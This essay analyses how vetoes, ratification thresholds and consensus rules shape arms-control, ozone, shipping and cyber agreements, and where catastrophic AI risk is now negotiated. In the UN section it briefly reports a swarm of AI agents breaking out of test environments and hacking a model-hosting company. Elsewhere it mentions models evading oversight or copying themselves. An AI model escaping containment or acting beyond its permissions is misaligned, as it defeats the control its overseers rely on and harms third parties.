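Starting with a small group does not prevent blocking if every member keeps a veto. Governments coordinate their export controls through four main clubs, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, and SIPRI describes all four as informal groups that work by consensus. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its 42 members agree on a common list of goods and then control exports under their own laws. If each member independently had a 1% chance of objecting, a proposal to add something to the list would have a 66% chance of passing.

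Russia is one of the 42 members. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it has vetoed several additions to the lists. In a memorandum, the European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for the difficulty of reaching agreement. Members still updated the lists in 2025, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), though SIPRI calls the recent updates incremental.

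Russia is blocking controls on advanced chips, a technology in which it is far behind, but its veto does little for its own supply because the United States, the European Union and Japan had already banned most such sales to Russia after the invasion. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Russia values its membership as a sign of international status and as a way to veto proposals that could harm its interests. These motives fit a concern for great-power standing better than a plan to catch up. The other members cannot expel Russia, because the group has no expulsion procedure and creating one would need Russia's consent.

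Several governments got around the veto because each controls its own exports. In 2024 France, Britain, Canada, Italy and Spain tightened their national controls on advanced technologies such as chips and quantum computers. On 6 September the United States added controls on quantum computers, chip-making equipment and the technology behind GAAFET, a transistor design used in the most advanced chips. The American rule included a licence exception, which lets exporters ship to countries with equivalent controls without applying for permission each time. Eleven countries had already adopted or announced similar controls. According to CSIS's timeline, the Netherlands and Japan expanded theirs within two days of the American rule.

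The licence exception is a small-scale example of this method. A country that adopts the founders' rule gets easier trade with them, and no member of Wassenaar can veto the arrangement.

The European Union needed another step, because its common list normally copies what the export-control groups decide. Seven or more member states adopted their own lists, and Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, a law firm's briefing, points out that these could differ in wording, legal form and coverage. Goods move freely inside the Union, so an exporter could in principle ship through a member state without the control. In September 2025 the Commission added the blocked items to the common list, relying on the member states' statement that they had all accepted further commitments to control them. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a software company's guide, describes a later update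 to the list in a regulation from November 2026.

States adopted the most consequential chip controls outside Wassenaar. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted China's ability to buy and make high-end chips, as *The United States Announces Export Controls* reports. The Netherlands and Japan, which make most of the other specialised machines for producing such chips, followed in 2023. This worked because few countries make the machines. A small group would find it much harder to control a product with dozens of suppliers, and CSIS counts nearly 150 countries with weak oversight of dual-use exports.

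Members can therefore get around a veto on export controls by adopting matching national controls. But these controls don't limit what a state builds for itself, and they may encourage it to build more. China, which is outside Wassenaar, has objected to the chip controls as an attempt to hold back its development. According to CSIS, European governments fear that a new group openly aimed at China would provoke Beijing and damage trade.

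### Who has to ratify before a treaty binds anyone

A treaty's entry-into-force threshold can give back the veto that its supporters worked to avoid:

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | August 1963 | October 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The same three and 40 others | July 1968 | March 1970 |
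| Montreal Protocol on ozone | 11, covering two-thirds of consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Comprehensive test ban | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Any 50 | September 2017 | January 2021 |

The 44 states that must ratify the comprehensive test ban before it takes effect are those that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Russia, China and Britain wanted the list to include India, Israel and Pakistan, so that no state close to having a modern arsenal could stay free to test. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), but it is not one of the 44. Eight of the 44 have not ratified: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. A ninth, Russia, ratified in 2000 but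 revoked its ratification in 2023.

India lost the 1996 vote on the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the treaty gave it a second veto by requiring 44 listed states, including India, to ratify before it could enter into force. Requiring so many ratifications would be risky even if each state were likely to ratify. If each of the 44 had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would do so would be about 10%.

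The ban has mostly held anyway, and the treaty's network of monitoring stations is running. But the parties cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. That matters more than it did a few years ago. Lederer reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny.

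The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave more weight to states that consumed more of them. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, it could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Only a state or bloc with more than a third of consumption could have held it up alone, so lagging states, which by definition used little of the chemicals, had no veto. Large producers also knew that their main competitors would face the same limits. The treaty took effect on the first possible date.

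A treaty that takes effect only once states with a set share of the problem have joined needs something countable. Governments could estimate tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, but nobody has an agreed count of autonomous weapons. This rule also gives the most weight to the states that caused the problem, and developing countries complained that rich countries had done most of the damage. The nuclear ban treaty avoids both difficulties because any 50 states could bring it into force by ratifying it. It entered into force in a little over three years, although no nuclear-armed state had joined.

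### Making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol's founders used trade restrictions to press outsiders to join. Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* bars members from importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later from exporting the chemicals to them. It extends the import ban to products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and commits members to discouraging the export of technology for making the chemicals.

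Suppose trade in these goods with the whole world is worth 10 to a country, and members close their markets to it if it stays out. Its loss then depends on how much of the trade the members control. One country would pay 3 to comply with the protocol. Another, which plans a large refrigerator industry, would pay 8, or 5 if a fund covered 3 of the cost:

| Members' share of trade | Loss from staying out | Compliance costs 3 | Compliance costs 8 | Compliance costs 8, fund pays 3 |
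|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| 40% | 4 | Joins | Stays out | Stays out |
| 67% | 6.7 | Joins | Stays out | Joins |
| 90% | 9 | Joins | Joins | Joins |

The third row is roughly where the protocol started, because its threshold required members to account for two-thirds of consumption. Each country that joins raises the loss for those still outside. If members had only 10% of the trade, the same penalty would have persuaded neither country. The order of the steps therefore matters, and a few small states that threatened outsiders would mostly hurt themselves.

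China and India were in the position of the second country. They used little of the chemicals in the 1980s but expected to use far more, and they refused to join on the original terms. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for its first three years and a promise of up to $80 million more if other large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten extra years to meet most of the limits. This is the most successful case of founders winning over lagging states that had a serious stake in catching up, and the founders used money and extra time as well as penalties.

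Outsiders can fairly call such measures coercion by a group they had no part in founding. The protocol partly addressed this complaint by letting members trade with a non-member that could show it met the limits, so the penalty depended more on conduct than on membership. All 193 UN member states have since joined.

Trade measures work against a state that stays out to save money, but are much weaker against one that stays out for security, as India's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed. They also depend on members enforcing them despite losing sales. That was easier with the chemicals, because few companies made them and substitutes were on the way. But a government can build an autonomous drone from ordinary parts such as cameras and cheap chips, and members could not close their markets to those without doing themselves enormous harm.

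### Changing the rules without a new veto

Rules on a fast-moving technology soon need revision, and each revision gives states another chance to block agreement. Under the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties must first try for consensus on tightening the limits on ozone-depleting substances. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, and since 1990 that majority has had to include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision then binds every party, including those that voted against it. According to the United Nations *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*, limits tightened in Copenhagen in late 1992 took effect for all parties the next September, whereas an ordinary amendment, such as the one agreed in London in 1990, binds only the states that ratify it.

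The parties have never needed the vote, though the possibility of one probably discouraged holdouts. The clause also addresses a lagging state's fear that a rule will outlive its purpose, because a qualified majority can loosen a limit as well as tighten it. The majority can only adjust limits on chemicals already on the list. In practice the parties have added new ones by amendment, which a government can refuse to ratify. A state that joins also accepts limits it has not yet seen, and if it is outvoted, its last resort is to withdraw with a year's notice.

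The early conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment formally, and governments seldom got round to it. IMO's *Conventions* records that none of the 1966 to 1973 amendments to the 1960 safety convention won enough acceptances. The agency then introduced "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. For most technical rules in the 1974 safety convention, blocking an amendment takes objections from more than a third of the parties, or from states that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments now usually take effect within 18 to 24 months.

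Under tacit acceptance, a government that does nothing counts as agreeing, and one that objects alone cannot stop the others. This procedure does not overcome an organised group of opponents, as the IMO found with its plan to charge ships for their carbon emissions. The agency approved the draft by vote in April 2025 and planned to adopt it that October.

*The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account of the October meeting by the shipping association BIMCO, describes two procedural challenges. Some states proposed explicit acceptance, under which the plan would take effect only after enough governments had formally approved it. The draft's first deadline was 1 January 2028, so if approval took a long time, some requirements could have applied to dates already past. Before a vote on this proposal, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion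 passed by 57 to 49, with 29 states abstaining or absent, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

The United States had campaigned hard against the plan and threatened its supporters with visa restrictions and port fees. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt net-zero framework* reports that China and India voted to postpone, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea, which had backed the plan in April, abstained. If the 106 states that voted on postponement had split the same way on the plan itself, it would have won only 46% of the votes, short of the two-thirds needed for adoption. The opponents did not need a veto, because more than a third of the votes would have been enough to block the plan.

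The delay grew longer when the committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 but did not reopen the adjourned session. Several delegations had begun to argue that compulsory payments fall outside the convention, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most states, by then including China, still backed the plan. The meeting nevertheless approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks. This outline would let companies meet their targets by investing in cleaner shipping, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

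Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the new rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a vote could make it harder to write guidelines and check compliance later. Small islands had the most to lose from the delay, and Tonga warned that the outline only postponed the main disputes.

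### Deciding without the offender

The remaining clause removes one state's veto over one decision. In January 1992, with Yugoslavia at war, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe agreed in Prague that it could act without the consent of a state responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. Diplomats call this "consensus minus one". CVCE (2005), a research centre on European history, explains that the rule was meant to stop a single state from blocking action on its own conduct. The Prague text allows only political declarations or other political steps that apply outside the offender's territory.

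That July, the conference used the rule to suspend Serbia and Montenegro, which then called itself Yugoslavia. It planned to review the suspension by October, but the country returned only in November 2000, after the fall of Slobodan Milošević. *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*, published by the OSCE, the conference's successor, calls this the only use of the rule.

Yugoslavia complained, in a document that the United Nations circulated in 1992, that a forum for dialogue was becoming one for accusation and punishment, and that it had lost its say in decisions about its own territory. This is a serious objection to any rule that lets members judge which of them has lost its vote. In this case the members could point to a war and to commitments that Yugoslavia had already accepted. A state that blocks a new arms treaty has normally broken no commitment, so the rule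 would not apply to it.

A state with one ally can also defeat the rule. After 2022 the organisation could not use it against Russia while Belarus was willing to object. A rule of consensus minus two might work against that pair, but it would not work against an objector with several allies. Even the successful use of the rule led to the loss of an observer mission. The conference had sent observers to Kosovo and two other regions of Serbia and Montenegro in 1992, but the government refused to extend their mandate while Belgrade remained suspended, and they left in July 1993.

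## Where is catastrophic AI risk negotiated now, and who can block there?

No official forum is yet negotiating a binding treaty on catastrophic AI risk, so lagging states have had little to block. Governments have instead produced declarations, dialogues and voluntary codes. Since 2025 the United States, which leads in AI, has refused to go along with these more often than any other country.

This is how the forums stood on 5 December 2026:

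| Forum | Members | How it decides | Who could stop a text | Catastrophic risk on the agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Each government signs or does not | Nobody alone | Central in 2023, marginal since 2025 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 193 states | Seeks general agreement | Any state, unless the General Assembly votes | Yes, among many subjects |
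| UN Security Council | 15 states | Nine votes and no veto | Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States | Yes, since September 2026 |
| Council of Europe | 46 states | Consensus preferred, two-thirds vote possible | Nobody alone | Not by name |
| G7 | 7 states and the EU | Consensus | Any member | In a voluntary code |
| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Any member, in principle | Planned for 2027 |
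| US–China dialogue | 2 states | Both must agree | Either | Yes, narrowly |
| White House accord | The US government and six companies | Voluntary commitments | No foreign state | Partly |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits have no fixed membership and no voting rule. The host drafts a declaration and collects signatures, so a government that dislikes the text can refuse to sign but can't stop others from signing.

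At the first summit, in November 2023, Britain persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU to sign the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain had not invited Russia. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named more specific dangers, such as models that help people make biological weapons or that evade human oversight. China attended but did not sign, for reasons that are unclear. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined a separate set of safety commitments at the same summit.

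About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text contained too little on national security and lacked practical clarity on global governance.

Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Its commitments were voluntary, and it contained very little about catastrophic risk. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The number of signatories had roughly tripled in just over two years, while the declarations had become vaguer about the danger. A host that wants as many signatures as possible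 has much the same reason to weaken a text as the chair of a consensus forum, even though no single state can force it to.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up two bodies, both limited to non-military AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to all 193 members. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence but do not make policy. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the appointments.

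The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes avoiding catastrophic harm as central to the meeting, alongside safety and fairness. The panel presented a preliminary report there, warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

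Governments did not have to agree on a text in Geneva. Instead, the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Because the summary was the co-chairs' own account, they could record that states still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

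Objectors will have more to block at the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations "to agree on common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a high-level review of the UN's digital policy in September 2027. The 193 governments normally agree by consensus. The Assembly could still vote on the result, but an outvoted United States would probably not feel bound by it.

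The Security Council also held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, on 23 September 2026. France called the meeting. As background, the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models.

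Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting, Russia's deputy ambassador wanted humans to stay in control of AI but said that each state should decide how. He also insisted that talks be intergovernmental and based on consensus, which would give Russia a veto over any agreement they produced.

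The UN Security Council meeting was a briefing, so there was no draft to veto. If the Council considered binding rules, any of its five permanent members could veto them, while a state that lags in AI and holds a temporary seat would have one vote out of fifteen.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested to the Council that governments begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Such a ban would suit a consensus forum, because most governments have already renounced biological weapons and would lose little by agreeing, but it would do much less to prevent loss of control. Amodei also proposed systems for evaluating frontier models and verifying compliance, which would require more from the states that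 have such models.

### A European treaty and two clubs

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI and opened it for signature in September 2024. Russia could not obstruct it because the Council had expelled Russia in March 2022. China did not take part in the negotiations. The United States took part as an observer and signed under President Biden. Britain, Israel and the EU also signed. The treaty enters into force once five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it.

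The convention obliges its parties to manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. It does not name catastrophic risk, and even if it did, its exemptions would greatly limit its reach. It excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. According to press reports during the negotiations, the United States pushed to limit the convention to public bodies, so a state that leads in AI seems to have done more to narrow it than any state that lags.

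The G7 consists of the United States and six other rich democracies that are its close partners, which makes agreement easier. In 2023 its members published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies that follow it are expected to test for dangers such as models helping to make biological weapons or copying themselves. China is not a member and has no say in the code.

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States, China and Russia, also works by consensus. Two days before its leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the senior Chinese official Chen Xu said that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, with a focus on safe and responsible use (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026). At the leaders' meeting, President Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts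 to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, since a general agreement on responsible use does not commit anyone to regulation.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

The G20 brings together the largest economies, and Britain chairs it in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that he wanted its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Burnham's concern was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

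- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The compact is only a proposal so far. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish suggested international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The institute has told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

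The G20 has no charter or voting rule and adopts its declarations by consensus. If each of its 21 members had an independent 1% chance of objecting, a text would pass 81% of the time, far more often than in the CCW. But the members include the United States, China, Russia, India, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, several of which have resisted international rules on AI or autonomous weapons. The chance of at least one objection is therefore much higher than the 1% assumption implies.

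The G20 can also adopt a declaration without every member's agreement. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and insisted that there could be no leaders' declaration without its agreement. The others adopted one anyway, although Argentina declined to endorse it. A British chair could try the same if one government held out. This would be harder if the objecting government attended, and a statement on frontier AI without the United States would leave out the country where most of the relevant companies are based.

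Washington may object less to the content of the guardrails than to their source. The American government is already asking its own companies to hire outside auditors, which is close to the third guardrail, and its officials talk about keeping human judgment in command. Russia told the Security Council that it favours human control. Both could probably sign a statement of principle that left each state to apply it, but a standard that outsiders can check is likely to be harder to agree on.

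Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A government that delays the compact could therefore delay British legislation.

### Washington and Beijing

Direct talks between the United States and China need only two governments to agree. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Americans call the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the Trump administration's term for all AI, while the Chinese call it the AI Dialogue, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In *China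 and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) reports for the Associated Press that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such working groups could stop problems from escalating.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Ten days later he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The reported agreement goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it is one official's account of a conversation, and "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to writing the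 software.

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on its most advanced models. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This fits the idea that the leading country gains less from an agreement that binds both sides equally, although China can safely call for coordination as long as it expects the United States to refuse.

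### An accord without other governments

The White House has also made an agreement with companies. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dating from 29 September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.

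No foreign government can block the accord, which is one reason it could move from signature to deadlines for auditors in about two months. It also covers a large share of frontier AI, because most of the leading developers are American. But it does not cover Chinese developers, and other countries have no right to see what the auditors find. The commitments are voluntary, so a company or a later president could drop them. The accord avoids blocking by leaving out everyone who might block, including governments whose companies would have to follow any worldwide rule.

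### What the cyber-security talks gave up

The UN's talks on cyber security are the best evidence that a consensus process on a contested technology can survive. From 2021 to 2025, a working group open to all UN members discussed how states should behave in cyberspace. The General Assembly required the group to act by consensus, but Ebo and Prizeman record that it adopted three progress reports and a final report despite Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine during those years.

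The group produced some practical results. It agreed in principle in 2022 to set up a global directory of officials that other governments can contact about cyber incidents, and launched it in May 2024. Its final report, in July 2025, created a permanent body called the Global Mechanism.

The chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, circulated the last draft overnight, described it as a "finely balanced package" and refused to reopen it. Delegations had to choose between the whole text and possibly no permanent body. The session record in dig.watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) shows who was disappointed:

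| What the final report left out | Who regretted it |
|---|---|
| A separate section on international law | The Arab Group, with Canada, Australia and Ireland also wanting more on the subject |
| A voluntary fund and a fellowship programme for poorer countries | The Arab Group |
| Fairer rules for admitting outside organisations | Portugal |
| A commitment to negotiate a binding convention | Russia and its allies, who want one |

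Governments on both sides gave something up, and that is probably why nobody objected. The most serious loss was the section on international law. In 2017 a smaller UN expert group on the same subject had failed to agree on a report after Cuba publicly opposed wording on self-defence and the law of war, arguing that it would help to justify military responses to cyber operations. Cuba was far behind the main cyber powers, so a lagging state helped to stop a text on a new technology. It feared how stronger states would use the rules, and had no obvious programme of its own to protect. Eight years later, the larger group kept its consensus by saying little about international law.

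The permanent body works by consensus too. At its first meeting, on 30 March 2026, Russia said that consensus applied to every aspect of the work, "both political and procedural", and that the chair could not choose who would run the body's two thematic groups. Mexico replied in effect that consensus should not serve as a veto, according to dig.watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Russia also complained about how officials had handled the choice of chair but let the appointment through. If Russia's reading of consensus prevails, one state could hold up the body's routine business, as happened in the CCW in November.

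A similar body for AI could run a directory for reporting incidents and keep rivals in contact. Consensus on limits for frontier models would be much harder to reach. The cyber group's commitments were voluntary, and no government had to give up a capability to accept them.

### Has a lagging state blocked anything yet?

No lagging state is publicly known to have blocked an agreement on catastrophic AI risk. Since January 2025, the United States has been the main obstacle. It refused to sign the Paris declaration, voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel, and opposed global governance of AI, first in the Security Council and then in Shenzhen.

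These US refusals did not block either step. Other governments signed the Paris statement without the United States and appointed the panel over its objection. US opposition mainly discourages governments from proposing anything stronger, because binding rules on frontier AI would be worth much less without the leading country.

The American lead in AI only partly explains the refusals. The United States was also ahead under Biden, yet it signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed by consensus in March 2024. The policy changed partly because Trump wants to preserve that lead and partly because his administration dislikes international bodies more broadly, as it showed when it dissociated itself from parts of the cyber report that had nothing to do with American technology.

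The other refusals do not show lagging states acting together. Britain, which is behind in frontier AI but hosts strong laboratories, rejected the Paris text partly because it wanted more on security. China came closest to acting as a follower holding back when it did not sign the Seoul statement, but it had signed at Bletchley six months earlier and signed again in Paris and New Delhi. Paraguay has almost no advanced AI, and its vote against the panel looks more like support for the United States than an attempt to catch up.

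Lagging states' record of not blocking agreements is weak evidence of how they would behave in a real negotiation. Most of the texts they have faced required no concessions from them, and Russia, the most likely of them to object, was not invited to Bletchley. Russia will have more influence in 2027, because its government is among those meant to agree to both the Dialogue's common understandings and the Manchester Compact.

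## Which states must be inside an agreement on catastrophic AI risk for it to work?

How much damage a lagging state could do by refusing to sign depends on what the agreement would achieve without it. The landmine ban achieved a good deal without Russia, but an agreement on catastrophic AI risk might achieve much less if one important state stayed out, because a disaster that began there could reach every signatory. Few states could cause such a disaster today, but the number may grow quickly.

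### One careless state

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global problems by whose efforts decide the outcome. Eradicating smallpox was a "weakest-link" problem that depended on the countries least able to stop the disease, because the virus could spread again from any place where it survived. The last natural case appeared in Somalia in 1977. By contrast, one capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody. The benefits of a humanitarian ban grow with each country that joins.

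Catastrophic AI risk could resemble smallpox or a humanitarian ban, depending on how dangerous one careless state is. Suppose that five states could build a dangerous system, that their risks are independent, and that joining the agreement makes a state careful. In the low-risk version, a careless state has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over a decade and a careful one has a 0.2% chance. In the high-risk version, the chances are 50% and 1%:

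| States inside the agreement | Chance of catastrophe, low-risk version | Chance of catastrophe, high-risk version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 97% |
| 1 of 5 | 7.9% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.8% | 52% |
| All 5 | 1.0% | 5% |

In the low-risk version, every new member helps about equally, as in a humanitarian ban. In the high-risk version, the first state to join reduces the danger by 3 percentage points and the last by 47. Someone who thinks each careless state adds a percent or two should be fairly content with an agreement that four of the five states join.

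Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is much closer to the high-risk version. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI, and they regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. They doubt that AI risk could resemble the asteroid case, with careful developers using AI to defend everyone else as some people hope, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

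*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that most policy goals would need some assurance that norms are "upheld globally by all relevant actors", but that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably not matter, because the main danger comes from the most powerful models. On that view, a state is relevant if it could train such a model or help someone else do so.

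### Who could build frontier AI now

Only the United States and China clearly qualify as builders. In a database that the writer Dror Poleg charted up to August 2026, the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. The strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind.

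Ownership of the chips is even more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of China's main sites has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 5% as much.

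The essential equipment also comes from only a few places. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that the chips need, and Japan supplies other machines and materials. All four places are behind in frontier AI, yet any of them could weaken a limit on chips by selling freely to a state outside the agreement. Taiwan isn't a UN member, so it could not sign a treaty open only to UN members and would have to make its commitments through its own laws or an arrangement with Washington.

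### Downloadable models and smaller training runs

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

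A group that wants to misuse AI may not need to build its own model, because some companies publish their models' weights. A government that signs later cannot recall the copies already on its citizens' computers. To limit this danger, the most important states to include are therefore those whose companies publish weights, at present mainly China.

Downloaded weights also give a lagging developer a head start in training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capabilities index. A state could download someone else's model and start at the second stage, although that stage also takes chips and skilled people.

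Training from scratch may need less computing power than outsiders had assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed data on how the company trains its models. According to Radar Digital, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

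An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run gets 40% of that in practice, the time it takes depends on the cluster:

| Size of training run | 10,000 H100s | Horinger (81,000) | Colossus 2 (1.5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 1 month | 4 days | 5 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 9 months | 5 weeks | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 1 year | 19 days |
| 10²⁸ | 79 years | 10 years | 6 months |

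At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, 10,000 H100s would cost $300 million to $400 million, which dozens of governments could afford. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take these chips most of a year, so a state could train a model with that much compute slowly, without a giant data centre.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" in "most models" leaves open the possibility that the strongest models used more computing power. Nesov guessed that matching Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would take about 10²⁶ operations even with the latest training methods. If so, Horinger could do it in weeks, but it would be difficult on a small secret cluster.

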